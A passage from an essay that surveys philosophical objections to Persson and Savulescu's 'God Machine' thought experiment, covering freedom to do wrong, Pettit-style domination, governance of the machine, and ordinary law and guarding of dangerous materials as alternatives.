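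The machine doesn't change people's motives, so the danger returns as soon as it stops working. Suppose a billion people can cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of deciding to. The machine would then block about 1,000 such decisions a year, or nearly three a day. If it broke down for one day, and people acted as soon as they decided to, the chance of a catastrophe that day would be about 94%. A society that let this many people gain that ability because it trusted the machine would be in more danger during a breakdown than one that had never built it.

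It is also unclear whether the machine could leave values alone. *objections to the god machine thought experiment* questions whether the story makes sense, given how beliefs and desires normally relate to intentions. For example, a man may hate his rival, believe the rival deserves to die and be holding a loaded gun. If the machine removes only his intention to shoot, he will probably form it again a moment later. To stop him for long, the machine might have to change what he believes or wants.

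### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks doing good is not a choice for someone who cannot do wrong, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He would not wish to give up freedom to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice.

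*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that his phrase can mean at least two things. A man in handcuffs has lost some freedom of action, but he can still decide to hit someone, even if he fails. The God Machine also takes away freedom of choice, because it prevents the decision.

Persson and Savulescu reply with an example based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. A woman's brain contains a mechanism that would make her decide to do the right thing if she were about to decide to do wrong. She considers the reasons and decides to do right, so the mechanism never acts. She seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else, although she could not have decided otherwise. Similarly, someone who stays in a room because he likes the company stays freely, even if, unknown to him, the door is locked.

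In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answers with cases in which people lose a freedom without finding out. Officials might secretly cancel the passport of someone who never travels again. Seriously ill people sometimes save up painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and the machine might replace their pills with sugar. Harris thinks these people have lost something even if they never try to use the passport or the pills.

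Both sides seem to be right about their own examples. The man in the locked room stays freely, but he is not free to leave. So people under the God Machine could deserve credit for many of their good decisions and still have lost a freedom. Persson and Savulescu accept this loss in *Enharrisment*, where they say that the machine undermines freedom but might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

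In practice, though, credit would be hard to give. If a man dropped a plan to kill his brother, neither he nor his family could tell whether his conscience or the machine had stopped him.

Specker and colleagues quote Savulescu and Persson's argument that "We are not free to commit serious crime even now", because the law punishes it. The machine would make such crimes impossible, but Savulescu and Persson think sparing the victims would outweigh the lost freedom. Harris had objected that nobody could learn from moral mistakes under the machine. Savulescu and Persson reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs. They also cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about parents who tortured their little daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil if it requires such suffering.

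Douglas compares the value Harris places on the freedom to do wrong with the free-will defence in theology, which holds that God allows evil because the freedom to do it outweighs the harm. Even someone who cares only about freedom has a reason to doubt this in the case of murder, since the victim loses all of hers. Harris's view is more persuasive when people disagree about whether an act is wrong at all. The patient who saves up painkillers may think she has a right to use them, but with the machine, someone else would already have decided that she does not.

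### A power that never acts

In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow argues that people under the God Machine would be unfree even if it never acted. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master could interfere in every part of the slave's life but so far has not wanted to. Most people would say that the slave is not free, because he lives at the master's mercy. The God Machine could control any motive with the methods it uses against murderous ones, so Sparrow concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether.

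Harris made a similar charge, comparing acceptance of the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine would restrict people only slightly, as the laws of a decent state do. This is a poor answer to Sparrow, because the slave in Pettit's example also suffers very little interference. To answer Sparrow, they would have to show that nobody could turn the machine to other uses.

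They do suggest some limits. An elected assembly could review the machine and decide borderline cases. Killing and torturing innocent people without their consent would be on a permanent blacklist, and other acts would be on a list of those permanently allowed. If assembly members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would change their minds.

A permanent list protects people from a bad assembly, but no later assembly can correct mistakes in the list. If the voters of Huck Finn's Missouri had set up the machine, they might well have listed helping a slave to escape as a grave wrong, and Huck could not have saved Jim. Without permanent lists, though, whoever controlled the assembly could control everyone's mind. Persson and Savulescu's compromise makes only the clearest cases permanent, but someone would still have to decide who counts as "innocent" in a war.

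The machine might have to do that job. Harris thinks it would have to reason for itself and could reach terrible conclusions. For example, it might decide to make all future children blind on the grounds that beautiful sights lead people into temptation. Persson and Savulescu answer the worry about malfunction by pointing out that many people trust a God who allows atrocities. This comparison gives nobody a reason to trust the machine, though it may trouble some believers. Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use the story to test whether people have good reasons for disliking the idea.

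Sparrow's further objection applies to more realistic technology too. If people cannot handle the dangerous tools they already have, it is hard to see why anyone should trust them with a tool for changing motives. An authoritarian government could use it to make people docile, which is probably easier than making them act for the right reasons. Sparrow also expects dictators to claim that science has shown them to be morally enhanced. These risks are a problem for Gordon and Ragonese, because their first stage would put some of the most capable scientists to work on such a tool, and their second would require an official test of whether it works.

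Sparrow thinks that only a society with strong democratic institutions and an educated public that respects people's rights could safely use moral enhancement, and that such a society would probably not need it. The first claim seems right, but the second is less convincing, because a well-run democracy can still contain one man who releases a lethal virus, and a few such people are enough for Persson and Savulescu's argument.

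### Ordinary law and guarded materials

Societies already prevent a great deal of harm without knowing what people intend. Persson and Savulescu note that pilots, doctors and chefs could endanger hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing their position. These measures reduce exposure to the harm asymmetry and narrow it a little by making harm harder to cause.

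Laws work mainly by giving people reasons not to offend. A contented fraudster who fears prison may stop, but a fanatic who is ready to die has little to fear from punishment. The police have to find him before they can stop him. Persson and Savulescu say that people already approve when the authorities prevent a terrorist attack, and that the God Machine would do this particularly effectively. But police officers have to rely on what people say and do, and a court can ask them to justify an arrest. The machine would intervene before its target had done anything, and without the target ever knowing.

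Guarding dangerous materials requires no knowledge of anyone's intentions. Persson and Savulescu mention that there may be enough weapons-grade plutonium loose in the former Soviet Union for 20,000 bombs. Locking it up and guarding it keeps it from sadists, fanatics and careless people. In the earlier example of a million people able to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk was 63%. If only 1,000 of them could get the material, the risk would be 0.1%, even though everyone's knowledge and values stayed the same.

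This works less well for viruses. Guards can watch the remaining stores of smallpox in Russia and the United States, but scientists have already made the polio virus artificially, as Persson and Savulescu pointed out in a passage Harris quotes. Governments can try to control the equipment and ingredients for such work, but many legitimate laboratories need them too.

People also have to trust the guards, inspectors and police. A corrupt guard can open one store, whereas someone who took over the God Machine could control everybody. But having many stores makes it more likely that one will lose material. If 100 stores each have a 0.1% chance per year of losing material, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that at least one will. The thief would still have to turn the material into a weapon, which would give the police some time to find him.
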